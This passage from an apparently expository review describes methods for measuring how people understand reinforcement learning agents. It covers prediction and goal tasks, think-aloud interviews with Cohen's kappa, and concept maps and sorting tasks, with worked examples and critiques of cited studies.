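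The researchers recruited 90 people and excluded nine who never looked at the explanations, wrote nonsense or rushed. The 30 participants who saw no counterfactual pictures scored 0.8 on average, barely better than guessing. The 28 who saw pictures made by an older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw pictures made by the new method, GANterfactual-RL, averaged 1.65. The new method did significantly better than no pictures (p = 0.001) and than the old method (p = 0.038), even though its pictures often failed to make the agent take the intended action. In the researchers' tests on the three agents, between 46% and 59% of the new method's pictures succeeded, compared with 20% to 28% of the old method's.

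The better scores did not carry over to choosing an agent. For each pair, participants chose which agent should play for them if they wanted more points, and which if they wanted to survive longer. The researchers dropped one of the six questions because two agents survived for almost the same time, about 708 and 696 steps. On the other five, the groups did not differ significantly. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will collect more points, but the long-lived agent averaged 944 points, while the agent trained on the default reward averaged 2,036 and survived about a ninth as long.

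After the object task, people who saw the old method's pictures rated their satisfaction 3.20 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for people who saw no pictures (p = 0.004). A one-sided test of whether people who saw the new method's pictures were more satisfied than people who saw none gave p = 0.996, which means the ratings leaned strongly the other way. So the group that understood the agents best was, if anything, less satisfied than the group that understood them least. Some participants complained of visual artefacts in the pictures.

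### Ranking rewards with reward bars

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants to compare the agent's rewards two at a time and say which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent. Someone guessing at random among these three answers would be right a third of the time.

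After screening, the two experiments had 127 participants for a driving simulation and 159 for Ms. Pacman. In the driving simulation, four cars earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-most lane. The car called "Fast and Furious", for example, earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for the right-most lane. As in the 2021 study, participants saw either random moments or highlights. Half of the participants also saw reward bars, with still pictures instead of video to give them time to read the bars.

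Reward bars increased the share of correct comparisons in both experiments, whether people saw highlights or random moments (p = 0.014 and p = 0.018 in the driving simulation, p < 0.001 in Ms. Pacman). Without bars, highlights beat random moments only in Ms. Pacman (p = 0.002). Adding highlights to the bars did not significantly improve results overall, but it seemed to help when two rewards were close. When participants had to say whether "Fast and Furious" prioritised speeding up or changing lanes, 55% of those with bars and highlights were right, compared with 44% with bars and random moments, 26% with highlights alone and 18% with random moments alone. People without bars did no better than guessing.

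Self-ratings barely rose with these gains. In the driving simulation, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Ms. Pacman, the groups with highlights, bars or both gave mean ratings between 5.34 and 5.39, compared with 4.93 for random moments alone. Bars did not raise ratings above those for highlights, even though they led to much better answers.

Reward bars had an advantage in this test because participants had to identify which type of reward the agent prioritised, and they could often read the answer from the longest bar. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been "too suited" to their task. As with next-action tests, removing the bars before the questions would give a fairer measure of what people had learned.

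In their 2023 article, Huber and colleagues compare the three studies and report 37% of the maximum score for saliency maps, 50% for counterfactual pictures and 60% for reward bars. These percentages can't be used to rank the explanations because they don't share a scale. The first study deducted points for wrong objects, the second gave full points or none for each agent, and the third let people guess among three answers. It is also unclear how they reached 50% for their own method, since 1.65 out of 3 is 55%.

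### Finding what changed in the environment

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* tested whether people can work out why an agent fails when its surroundings change. Its 70 participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in a two-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava and milk straight from a cow, so that knowing how to make coffee would not help them.

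The researchers trained each agent in a world that never changed, deliberately making the agent too specialised to cope with any change. They then changed the world in one of four ways: removing an object the recipe didn't need, moving one it did need, blocking access to a needed object, or removing a needed object.

For each scenario, participants watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. Beside each snapshot, the 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to take the right action. A *world model*, a network that predicts how the world changes after an action, produced these pictures by running in reverse. To say what the researchers had tampered with, participants then chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases. One of the 16 combinations was right, so guessing would succeed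 about 6% of the time.

| What the researchers did | Right with explanation (37 people) | Right without (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a needed object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

Every difference was significant. The p-value for the combined result treats each person's four answers as independent, but this matters little because the difference is also significant in each scenario separately. The explanation group also reported higher satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), more trust (p ≈ 0.034) and less mental effort (p ≈ 0.0001). People took 3.55 minutes per scenario with the explanation and 3.68 without, a difference well within chance.

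Even with help, 27 of the 37 people got the first scenario wrong. It was also the only scenario in which the explanation group took longer on average (4.37 minutes compared with 3.80), although that difference wasn't significant either.

The pictures helped people diagnose a failure they had just watched, but these results don't show that people could predict the next one. In principle, a participant could find the answer by comparing a snapshot with the picture beside it and spotting the missing or misplaced object. The researchers suggest that people could use such pictures to control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this.

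### Problems with the answer key

A task that asks people to identify an agent's goal may have no single correct answer if two goals lead to the same behaviour. Suppose one cart earns reward for coins and another for reaching the right-hand end of the track. Nobody could tell them apart from the ten rounds that Ana watched, though a layout with the gold nine steps away would separate them. Other differences in reward can't be detected by watching at all. For example, doubling the value of both coins would change the cart's reward function but none of its moves. In the 2021 study, the regular agent and the fear-ghosts agent behaved somewhat alike, because an agent caught by a ghost can't earn more points, so all the agents learn to avoid ghosts. Choosing very different goals solves the problem but makes the test easier than a real investigation, in which the suspected fault may be a slight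 shift in priorities.

The reward function may also be a poor guide to what the agent does. The 2023 study trained its agent on the game's default reward and counted blue ghosts as the right answer because they earn the most points. Septon and colleagues also trained an agent on rewards in nearly the same proportions, with an added penalty for dying, and found that it focused very strongly on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. They therefore watched each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games to decide what it prioritised. Each study may have been right about its own agent, since the training differed, but a researcher who applied the 2023 study's reasoning to Septon and colleagues' agent would have marked correct observers wrong.

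Agents that pursue their goals badly cause the same problem. If an agent rewarded for eating power pills only occasionally reaches them, a participant who reports that it wanders around eating normal pills has described it accurately but gets no credit. The 2021 study warns that its agents may not have attended to the objects their rewards were about as a person would. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that each agent achieves its own goal well. In the 2023 study, the agent rewarded for staying alive survived about nine times as long as the other two, so "survive" was a fair description of its goal. But even knowing the correct goal won't help people predict an incompetent agent. Everyone in the coffee study knew that the robot's goal was to make coffee, and the robot still failed whenever an object moved.

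For sub-goals, researchers have to write the answer key by hand. Gyevnar and Towers suggest choosing states and labelling each with a reasonable sub-goal that fits the agent's behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* used a short list of sub-goals for Pacman when it scored machine-written explanations: pursuing a pellet, a super pellet or a frightened ghost, or avoiding a ghost. Two of these labels fit a Pacman that runs from a ghost towards a super pellet. Researchers could have two people label every state separately and drop the states on which they disagree, but this would also remove moments in which the agent has two reasons for the same move.

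## Think-aloud sessions, interviews and the coding of what people say

Prediction tasks and goal lists can only detect ideas the researcher thought of in advance. Carla, who blames the cart's eight-step limit on a weak battery, gets every question right until somebody moves the silver coin. If a researcher lets her talk about the cart for a minute, she will probably mention the battery. But talk is harder to interpret than a multiple-choice answer, because people may give reasons that aren't their real ones, and two researchers may understand the same remark differently.

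### Ways to get people talking

The methods that *Measures for explainable AI* lists differ in when people speak and how much the researcher steers them.

| Method | What people do | Example with the cart | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Say what is on their mind during the task | "Right again. Oh, it's turned round." | Long transcripts that take many hours to analyse |
| Thinking aloud with probes | Also answer questions during the task | "What do you expect it to do now?" | Depends on the researcher's skill at asking |
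| Retrospection | Look back afterwards, often over a replay | "What did you think when it turned left?" | People forget, and fill the gaps |
| Structured interview | Answer a prepared list of questions | "How does it choose a direction?" | Covers only what the list covers |
| Teach-back | Explain the agent to the researcher | "Teach me how the cart works." | Explaining can itself improve understanding |

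Researchers often combine these methods. *Measures for explainable AI* describes a group of studies in which people watched a replay of two agents competing in a strategy game. The researchers paused it every few decisions, and participants predicted an agent's next action, described what it then did, and explained why. This gives researchers a prediction and an explanation for the same moment. The article also suggests asking people to imagine situations in which the system might go wrong, which Ben could not do because he thinks the cart always goes for gold.

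### When to believe the answers

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that verbal reports are data, like reaction times or eye movements, and that researchers need a theory of how people produce them. According to their theory, people can reliably report what they are attending to at the moment. They distinguish three levels of verbal report. At Level 1, a person says a thought that is already in words. At Level 2, the person puts an image or other non-verbal thought into words. Level 3 takes extra mental work, such as picking out only thoughts of a certain kind or working out a reason for an action.

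Reports about the past are weaker. After a long series of trials, people remember little about any one trial, and their repeated thinking has become automatic, which leaves few steps to report. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" therefore invites people to piece together an answer.

Specific answers are better evidence than a plain yes. Ericsson and Simon give the example of asking people who have just solved a problem whether they used subgoals. Someone could say yes without recalling how they solved it. If they immediately name subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence, it is hard to explain how they could do so without remembering them. Similarly, if Ben says he took distance into account, a researcher should ask when he did so and what he expected the cart to do.

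Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, are much more sceptical. They argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for a reason, people name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

In one experiment, people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up before electric shocks but never at pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds were not their heartbeat. Yet when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no sign of the change. In another experiment, people shifted their opinions after writing essays against their own views, but reported that they had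 held the new opinion a week earlier. Participants who are asked at the end of a study how their understanding of an agent has changed may not report the change accurately.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) concludes that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own data may reflect demand characteristics, which are cues that lead participants to behave as they think the experimenter expects. Ericsson and Simon reply to Nisbett and Wilson that the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to, which forced them to guess. A sceptic could answer that they concede a lot by accepting that people often can't observe their own reasons directly, since those reasons are usually what researchers want to know.

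The dispute matters less for questions about the agent, such as "Why did the cart turn left?", than for questions about the participant's own thinking. Even if Carla invents the battery to make sense of what she saw, it is part of her mental model if she goes on to use it in her predictions. "What convinced you of that?" asks about her own thinking, where Nisbett and Wilson expect errors. In the Ms. Pacman study, most participants who had saliency maps did not mention them when justifying their answers, but the maps may have influenced them without their noticing.

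### Whether talking changes the mental model

Ericsson and Simon predict that talking changes how people think only if the instructions call for information that they wouldn't otherwise attend to. In one test, a computer recorded all the information people looked up while making judgments, and this record was compared with what they said. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* reports that talking affected how long people took, but not which information they gathered, how much of it, or how accurate their judgments were.

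Asking people to explain is a bigger intervention. *Measures for explainable AI* cites evidence that explaining something to oneself improves learning, including when a teacher prompts it. Teach-back therefore teaches the person while measuring their mental model. In the follow-up to the StarCraft II study, participants had to write a reason for every prediction. This affected all the conditions alike, so it shouldn't have biased the comparison between them, but the scores may be higher than those of people who only watch.

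A probe can also make participants consider something they hadn't thought about, such as whether the agent remembers earlier games. The safest order is open questions first, then specific ones, with any teach-back after the prediction test. To measure the size of the effect, a researcher can include a group that stays silent and compare its predictive accuracy with that of the group that talks.

### From transcript to result

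Suppose Ana watches the cart and says, "It's heading for the end of the track again. Why did it slow down? I bet it goes right next time." A researcher would turn hours of such talk into a result as follows.

1. Cut the transcript into units, which may be sentences, questions or whole turns. Ana's remark has three.
2. Build a code set, a list of categories with a definition and an example for each. Ana's units might be "belief about the goal", "question" and "prediction". Researchers can borrow a set from earlier work, or sort remarks into groups until stable categories emerge.
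3. Have two people code the same sample separately.
4. Calculate how well they agree. If agreement is poor, they discuss the differences, sharpen the definitions and code a new sample.
5. Code the rest, usually with one person per transcript.
6. Count the codes, or compare the statements with an expert's account of how the agent works.

The simplest measure of agreement is a percentage:

percentage agreement = 100 × (units given the same code by both) / (units coded by both)

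Its weakness is that two people can agree often by chance, particularly when one code covers most of the units. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of units on which the coders agree, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. To get p_e, the researcher multiplies, for each code, the share of units the first coder gave that code by the share the second coder gave it, then adds up the products. The correction has the same form as the one for guessing in a prediction task. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

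In this invented example, two people read 100 statements and mark those that express a misconception about the agent.

| | Second coder: misconception | Second coder: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: misconception | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| First coder: other | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 statements, or 90%. But the agreement expected by chance is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. The percentage is high because many statements plainly contain no misconception. The coders agreed on only two of the 12 statements that at least one of them marked as containing a misconception. If misconceptions made up half of the statements and the coders still disagreed on ten, five in each direction, kappa would be 0.80. A researcher looking for rare misconceptions should therefore report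 kappa, and preferably the full table as well.

### Players who took a professional for an AI

Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, studied how experienced players try to make sense of an AI. They recruited 20 undergraduates who had played StarCraft II for at least ten hours, excluded computer science students, and had them work in pairs so that they would talk to each other. Each pair watched a 16-minute replay, which they could pause, rewind and explore, and wrote down the decisions they considered critical to the outcome. Afterwards the researchers played back a recording of the session and asked why the pair had chosen those decisions and why they had paused or clicked where they did.

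Both players were human professionals at a top tournament, because the researchers couldn't find a StarCraft AI that played well enough. The researchers labelled them "Human" and "CPU1" and told participants that the AI was unfinished and had flaws. Participants were generally convinced, and one remarked that the player "must have been programmed to spam".

Earlier research on other systems had found that users mostly ask why a system did or didn't do something. In this study, 148 of the 202 questions that participants asked aloud were about what was happening, and only 21 were about why. About half of the "why" questions followed something unexpected, and two pairs who described the play as standard asked none. A lack of "why" questions may therefore mean that people think they already understand.

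Two talkative pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, which could have distorted the totals. But at least half of every pair's questions were "what" questions, so the main finding doesn't depend on those two pairs.

The recordings also showed what people overlooked. Participants considered it important when a player built a new base, which happened eight times in the match. Eight pairs noted at least some of these moments, but only one pair noted them all. When something distracted a pair from a new base, it was nearly always fighting or troops that might be about to fight. Once the fighting started, participants stopped listing scouting as a critical decision, although they had said it mattered and the players continued to scout. A researcher couldn't learn from a wrong answer in a prediction task that the person had been watching the wrong part of the map.

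Penney and colleagues report an inter-rater reliability of 80% for each code set, based on samples of 20% to 34% of the material, but don't say how they calculated it. The figure for the questions came from an earlier set of recordings. If the 80% is plain percentage agreement, how far it exceeds chance depends on how evenly the codes were used. With the proportions in the final counts, 80% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.55 for the questions, most of which were "what" questions, and about 0.70 for participants' reasons for clicking somewhere, which were spread more evenly over four codes.

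Since the "AI" was a person, there was no trained policy to compare with participants' beliefs. The study therefore offers evidence of how people look for information about a supposed AI, but not of how accurate their mental models were. Penney and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs may also have held back some questions they didn't expect their partner to be able to answer.

### A word game with a trained agent

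In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) used agents trained first on word associations and then by reinforcement learning. In their game, Passcode, one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the secret word. An agent called WordBot gave the hints.

The researchers first wrote their own account of WordBot, based on its design and its performance in games. WordBot doesn't remember earlier rounds and rarely adjusts its hints after a wrong guess. It is better on food, where 11% of its hints are bad, than on places, where 35% are. Its design alone would have been misleading, because WordBot has access to a database with plenty of information about Paris, but its hints for Paris were "city", "usa" and "plant".

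In the first study, 11 people recruited from IBM played ten games each, alone or in teams of two, while thinking aloud, and then answered interview questions. The researchers sorted 100 utterances into ten codes. The most common code, at 18%, covered surprise, distress or mistrust after an odd move by the AI. Other codes covered looking for patterns (16%), what the AI knows (14%) and how much it remembers (12%). Some participants kept finding justifications for hints that were clearly unhelpful, while others blamed the AI at once and were slow to consider that they had misunderstood it. People often changed their mental model when they learned the secret word.

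The researchers used these themes to write a survey in which a higher rating means a stronger belief. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 89 people answered it after playing five or ten rounds as guessers. The researchers then compared the "winners", who won at least the median number of games, with the "losers".

| Belief about WordBot | Winners | Losers | p | What it really does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its hints to your guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.02 | Rarely adjusts them |
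| Remembers earlier games | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.01 | Doesn't remember them |
| Gives many antonyms as hints | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.01 | Gives antonyms 11% of the time |

The groups did not differ significantly on the other four questions, which were about synonyms, pop culture, places and food. People who played ten rounds did not give significantly different answers from those who played five, so extra practice on this scale did little to improve their mental models.

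The results fit the idea that a better mental model helps people win, but they don't establish it. Someone who keeps losing might start to suspect a hidden strategy, so the false beliefs could be a result of the losses. With seven questions, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would also require p-values below about 0.007, which these results probably don't meet.

### Six weeks with an office display

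A single session can't show how a mental model changes with everyday use. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed eight office workers for six weeks. Screens outside their managers' offices showed an estimate of how interruptible each manager was, on a scale from red to green. The system used statistical models rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers had fitted the models to sensor data, such as sound and keyboard activity, and to managers' own reports of how interruptible they were. For half of the workers, the screen also showed the readings that had contributed most to the estimate.

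The workers gave five interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each, the first before the screens went up. In the later interviews, the researchers asked the workers which sensors the system used, how important each was and how the system combined them, then had them check their answers against their recent experiences.

The workers named fewer sensors as the weeks passed, but about as many correct ones (2.1 on average in the first week and 2.0 in the last), so their lists became more accurate. But one worker wrongly rejected sound as a sensor because the screen hadn't changed after she talked in her manager's office.

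Their ideas of how the system combined the readings hardly changed. Two workers believed it followed a simple list of rules, two believed it recognised activities and ranked them by importance, and three believed it compared current activity with an average, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the interviewer asked why the screen might show red while the manager was free, this worker suggested that the manager hadn't yet pressed the key. *Measures for explainable AI* calls such arguments "knowledge shields" because they protect a simple but misleading idea from contrary evidence.

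Showing the sensor readings on the screen made no clear difference to how well workers understood the agent. Workers who learned about a new sensor from the screen one week had usually forgotten it by the next, and two of the three who understood the agent best had never seen the readings. The worker who believed the manager controlled the system manually did see them, and thought they were there to justify the manager's choice.

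Tullio and colleagues regard the stability of the workers' accounts as a sign that the interviews were reliable, because the workers had to describe the whole system each time. But people may repeat what they told the interviewer the week before to be consistent, so stable answers are only moderate evidence of a stable mental model.

### What talk adds, and what it costs

The main advantage of these methods is that they can reveal beliefs researchers would not expect. A researcher writing a multiple-choice question about the system's sensors would have had little reason to include "none, the manager does it", which is what the worker who believed in manual control thought. Once an interview has revealed such a belief, researchers can ask about it in a questionnaire for a larger group, as happened with WordBot's supposed memory.

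What participants say or write can help explain behaviour that measurements leave unclear. In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) tested agents that used reinforcement learning to predict a recurring hazard and warned the participant by vibration. The participant usually waited for one agent's signal but often moved before the other's. Brenneis and colleagues said that these timings alone couldn't establish how he was using either signal, so they also analysed the notes he wrote between trials. He was the only participant and a member of the research team, so his notes are weak evidence of how an outsider would see the agents.

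The main drawback of these methods is the time they take. Penney and colleagues' ten sessions produced more than five and a half hours of recordings before the interviews began. Tullio and colleagues interviewed eight workers five times each, for a total of 20 to 40 hours. For this reason, *Measures for explainable AI* suggests that 10 to 12 representative participants can be enough for this part of a study. If the quality of participants' mental models correlates with their performance, later studies can measure performance instead.

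A language model could do some of the coding, but researchers would have to check it as they would a second human coder. Two people would code a sample, the model would code the same sample without seeing their codes, and the researchers would compare the model's kappa with each person to the kappa between the two people. The sample should not include statements used to write the model's instructions. The researchers should check agreement on each code separately, because a model that handles the common codes well could still miss the rare misconceptions.

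The results also depend on the interviewer. If the interviewer asks "And what if the gold is further away?", Ben may give an answer he would never have volunteered. An interviewer who moves on will record that he didn't mention distance. A written script reduces such differences, but it stops the interviewer from following up on a surprising remark.

Finally, coders can only credit ideas that people express, so fluent speakers tend to do better. The same applies to written accounts, such as those that Anderson and colleagues scored with a rubric in their tank experiment. The amount people say can also be misleading. In Penney and colleagues' study, Pair 4 asked only one question aloud, while Pair 10 asked 89. Yet Pair 4 wrote down 45 critical decisions, more than any pair except Pair 10, so a researcher who counted only questions would have seriously underestimated how closely they were following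 the game.

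## Diagrams, concept maps and sorting tasks

When people describe an agent aloud, the listener has to infer how their ideas fit together. In a diagramming task, people show these connections directly by drawing boxes for the things that matter and arrows for how they affect one another. A diagram with labeled arrows is a *concept map*. *Q&A or Document-Based?* (2026) used concept maps to measure how well screen reader users understood sets of linked documents, partly because earlier critics had called verbal reports incomplete.

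### Turning a drawing into data

A researcher can read each labelled arrow as a short sentence. If an arrow labelled "lowers" runs from the box "distance" to the box "value", the person claims that distance lowers value. Two concepts and the relation between them make up a *proposition*. The researcher lists the concepts, relations and propositions in the drawing, does the same for an expert's diagram, and compares the lists.

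*Measures for explainable AI* illustrates this with a car's cruise control. An expert explains in three sentences that the control unit calculates the car's speed from a magnet on the turning drive shaft and controls a motor connected to the accelerator. The article counts ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions in this explanation, and suggests calculating what percentage of them also appear in a user's explanation.

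Participants can choose their own concepts or pick them from a list. *Validity of Concept Mapping for Assessing Mental Models of System Functioning* (Schmidt, Rix and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that a fixed list of concepts with free choice of labels is best for assessing differences in understanding. A fixed list makes scoring easier but limits what people can express. If the list for the cart leaves out "battery", Carla can't draw her theory, but including it may give Ben an idea he didn't have.

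### Completeness and correctness

Two shares summarise the comparison:

completeness = (expert's propositions that the person also has) / (all the expert's propositions)

correctness = (person's propositions that are right) / (all the person's propositions)

Completeness falls when people leave things out, and correctness falls when they add things that are wrong. Suppose an expert draws the cart's decision rule with five propositions:

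1. gold coin → *is worth more than* → silver coin
2. coin's points → *raise* → value of going towards it
3. distance to a coin → *lowers* → value of going towards it
4. discount factor → *sets the effect of* → distance
5. higher value → *decides* → cart's move

Ben, who thinks the cart always goes for gold, draws one arrow to show that the gold coin is worth more than the silver and another to show that a coin's points influence the cart's move. Carla draws four arrows. One also shows that gold is worth more than silver, and the others show that distance to the gold influences the cart's move, that distance drains the battery, and that the battery limits the cart's move.

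| | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 of 5, or 20% | 2 of 2, or 100% |
| Carla | 1 of 5, or 20% | 2 of 4, or 50% |

These figures include credit for two arrows that are true but not in the expert's diagram, Ben's from points to move and Carla's from distance to move. Both skip the step in which the cart works out a value. If a marker accepted only the expert's propositions, Ben's correctness would fall to 50% and Carla's to 25%, so researchers need to decide whether to accept such arrows before scoring.

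Ben appears to understand the cart better, but Carla, not Ben, correctly predicts that it will turn left when the gold is nine steps away. Ben wrongly thinks that distance makes no difference, so he doesn't draw an arrow for it. Correctness doesn't count missing arrows, and completeness counts this one like any other omission. One remedy is to ask people which of the listed concepts have no effect on the agent, so that a false belief like Ben's counts as a wrong answer.

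### Do better maps come from people who know more?

Schmidt and colleagues tested the validity of concept mapping with 58 apprentices in vehicle mechatronics at German vocational schools. The apprentices mapped a bike, a traffic system and a fuel temperature control system. They received the concepts in a computer program and added the arrows and labels. The 39 third-year apprentices had covered fuel temperature control in class, while the 19 second-years had not. If the method is valid, the two groups should do equally well on the everyday systems, and the third-years should do better on the fuel system.

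The content of the maps roughly followed this pattern. Schmidt and colleagues scored content by dividing the number of correct statements about how the system works by the number of propositions in a reference map. On the fuel system, third-years scored 0.57 and second-years 0.36. On the everyday systems, third-years scored slightly lower than second-years (0.61 against 0.72). Part of the gap on the fuel system comes from the reference map, which had 31 propositions for the second-years and 27 in the later version used for the third-years. Dividing both groups' correct statements by 27 would raise the second-years' score to about 0.42.

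This score differs from both completeness and correctness because it compares the person's right answers with the size of the reference map. Ben and Carla would each get 2/5, or 0.40, and Carla would lose no points for the battery. The score also ignored the direction of the arrows. When Schmidt and colleagues counted backward arrows as wrong, the third-years' score on the fuel system fell to 0.48 and the second-years' to 0.32. Direction would matter even more for an agent, since "value decides the move" and "the move decides value" are different claims.

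The groups differed much less in the structure of their maps. Schmidt and colleagues scored structure as the number of links that appear in both maps divided by the number that appear in either. On the fuel system, the second-years scored 0.16 and the third-years 0.14. Even on the everyday systems the average was only 0.41, although vehicle apprentices presumably know how a bike works.

The reference map is a likely cause. It followed a framework that puts a system's purpose at the top, its functions in the middle and its physical parts at the bottom. Two experts in diagnosing car faults helped build the map of the fuel system, and both said they would have put the physical connections at the centre. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that when the reference is unsuitable, a map's score reflects how well people can convert their mental model into the reference's form. They didn't test whether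 apprentices with better maps were better at solving problems with the system.

The method takes time. The apprentices spent a full 90-minute lesson watching three instruction videos and drawing three maps, and the drawing alone took over an hour. By comparison, the eight prediction clips in the StarCraft II study lasted 80 seconds in total.

### Sorting, choosing, spotting errors and comparing notes

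In *card sorting*, people group concept cards by how similar or related the concepts seem. In a variant, people rate how related each pair of concepts is, and a program called Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network. Neither method requires drawing skill, but rating takes longer as the list grows, since 20 concepts make 190 pairs. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that the data can be sparse and consist of similarity ratings. If Ben and Carla both put the gold and silver coins together, a researcher learns that they see the coins as alike. But if Carla put "distance" next to "cart's move", her sorting wouldn't show whether distance makes the cart more or less likely to go for a coin.

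In the *nearest-neighbour task*, people choose which of several explanations or diagrams is closest to what they believe. For the cart, one diagram might show it always going for gold, another a battery limiting its range, and a third the comparison of values. The task takes a minute and the answers need no coding. Like a goal list, it can only detect beliefs the researcher has included, and people may choose the most sophisticated diagram because it looks right. *Measures for explainable AI* lists the task's weakness as people overestimating their own understanding.

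In the *glitch detector task*, people look for errors in an explanation. A researcher could describe the cart correctly except for the sentence "It goes for gold at any distance". Carla would object to it, but Ben would not. The task suits false beliefs like Ben's, which don't show up in a diagram, but the researcher has to know which errors are worth including. Knowledge shields may also keep people from seeing an error. Someone who objects to every sentence will find every error, so a fair score also counts objections to true sentences.

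The *ShadowBox Lite* task asks people to list what is helpful and what is wrong in an explanation, then compare their list with an expert's. In the cruise-control example, a participant objects, "I do not think the cruise control detects the engine speed", although the explanation says that the control unit detects the rotation of the drive shaft. The objection suggests that the participant has mixed up two parts of the car, which a rating of the explanation would not have shown. The method is quick but may not draw out the whole mental model. Participants also learn from the expert's list, so any prediction test should come before they see it.

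### Whether the methods agree with one another

*Mental Model Assessments* (Evans, Jentsch and Hitt, 2001) found "very low convergence" between rating, mapping and sorting tasks, although *Measures for explainable AI* cites it as one of two works that are evidence that the methods can converge. In the study, 36 people rated, mapped and sorted the same 20 terms about driving. Convergence was measured as the average correlation between one person's results on the three methods. Different people using the same method agreed more than one person did across methods. Task order also affected the results.

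One defence of the methods is that sorting measures which concepts people think are alike, while mapping measures how they think one concept affects another. A person can be clear about one and vague about the other. If so, researchers can't treat sorting and map scores as interchangeable, or compare two explanations that different studies tested with different methods.

Other evidence is more favourable. Fiore, Fowlkes and Martin-Milham (2000), in *Convergence Or Divergence Of Expert Mental Models*, studied how instructors understand the behaviours involved in situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). They found substantial agreement between measures, but less between groups of experts. Experts' ideas may be more settled than those of Evans and colleagues' participants, and therefore easier to reproduce by another method, though the topics also differed. *[MM/AI] Mental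 Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a research workshop plan, still lists as an open question whether researchers can meaningfully compare elicited mental models within and across studies.

A person's diagram may also fail to match what they can predict. St-Cyr and Burns (2001), in *Mental Models and the Abstraction Hierarchy*, proposed comparing the mental models of people who operate complex industrial systems with a model of the environment they work in. *Measures for explainable AI* reports that in their 2002 experiment, users with more adequate diagrams did not do better on a prediction task. The article gives no figures, and its table of methods lists the experiment under card sorting, so it is unclear what the participants produced. Ben and Carla's scores suggest that the finding is plausible, but this account has too little detail to show how often people's diagrams and predictions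 fail to match.

### Diagrams of reinforcement learning agents

Researchers seem to have rarely, if ever, asked people to draw a reinforcement learning agent, and a search found no such studies. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) measured mental models with a written answer and predictions. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) studied what observers infer about how agents learn, using videos of two simulated robots in training and a questionnaire.

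The most closely related study is *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023). It asked people without a technical background to describe a situation in which a robot learns, both before and after they trained one, and related their answers to concepts that experts had identified. The researchers avoided the word "learning" when introducing the study, so as not to suggest an answer, and locked the final questions behind a PIN until the end. A diagramming study would need similar care, because a list of concepts suggests much more to participants than one word does.

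The main obstacle is drawing the expert's diagram. The cart's rule fits in five propositions because it has two coins and one formula. An agent that plays Ms. Pacman chooses its moves with a neural network that performs a very large number of small calculations on the screen image. A diagram of those calculations would be accurate but unreadable, so nobody could compare a player's drawing with it.

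A readable diagram has to simplify, and experts can reasonably simplify in different ways. A programmer might draw the screen feeding a network, the network producing Q-values, and the largest Q-value deciding the move. That diagram is correct for every agent of this type, so it doesn't show whether this particular agent avoids ghosts. Someone who has watched the agent might draw "ghost nearby → *causes* → flight", which describes this agent but will have exceptions.

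What the expert's diagram includes can greatly affect participants' scores. For example, the Q-values of Anderson and colleagues' tank exaggerate the penalty for hitting friends. If the expert's diagram includes this exaggerated penalty, almost every observer's completeness score falls. If it doesn't, a participant who noticed the exaggeration gets no credit for it, unless the marker accepts true propositions that the expert didn't draw.

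A causal model could serve as a reference that depends less on the expert's taste. It is a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A, with everything else held fixed, can change B. Madumal and colleagues gave participants such graphs as explanations, and *Measures for explainable AI* notes that people's diagrams can also contain causal connections. A participant's drawing and the reference would therefore have the same form. Researchers could also check each arrow by experiment. For example, with the gold nine steps away, moving the silver coin from two steps away to three makes the cart go right instead of left, so the silver coin's distance affects the cart's move. Researchers can rule out Carla's battery more simply, because the cart has no battery.

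Moving the gold from six steps away to seven lowers the value of going right from about 5.9 to 5.3 but doesn't change the cart's move. A researcher who tried only that change and looked only at the cart's move would wrongly remove the arrow that starts at distance. Researchers running these experiments should therefore test many states and, where the agent has Q-values, look at those as well as its actions.

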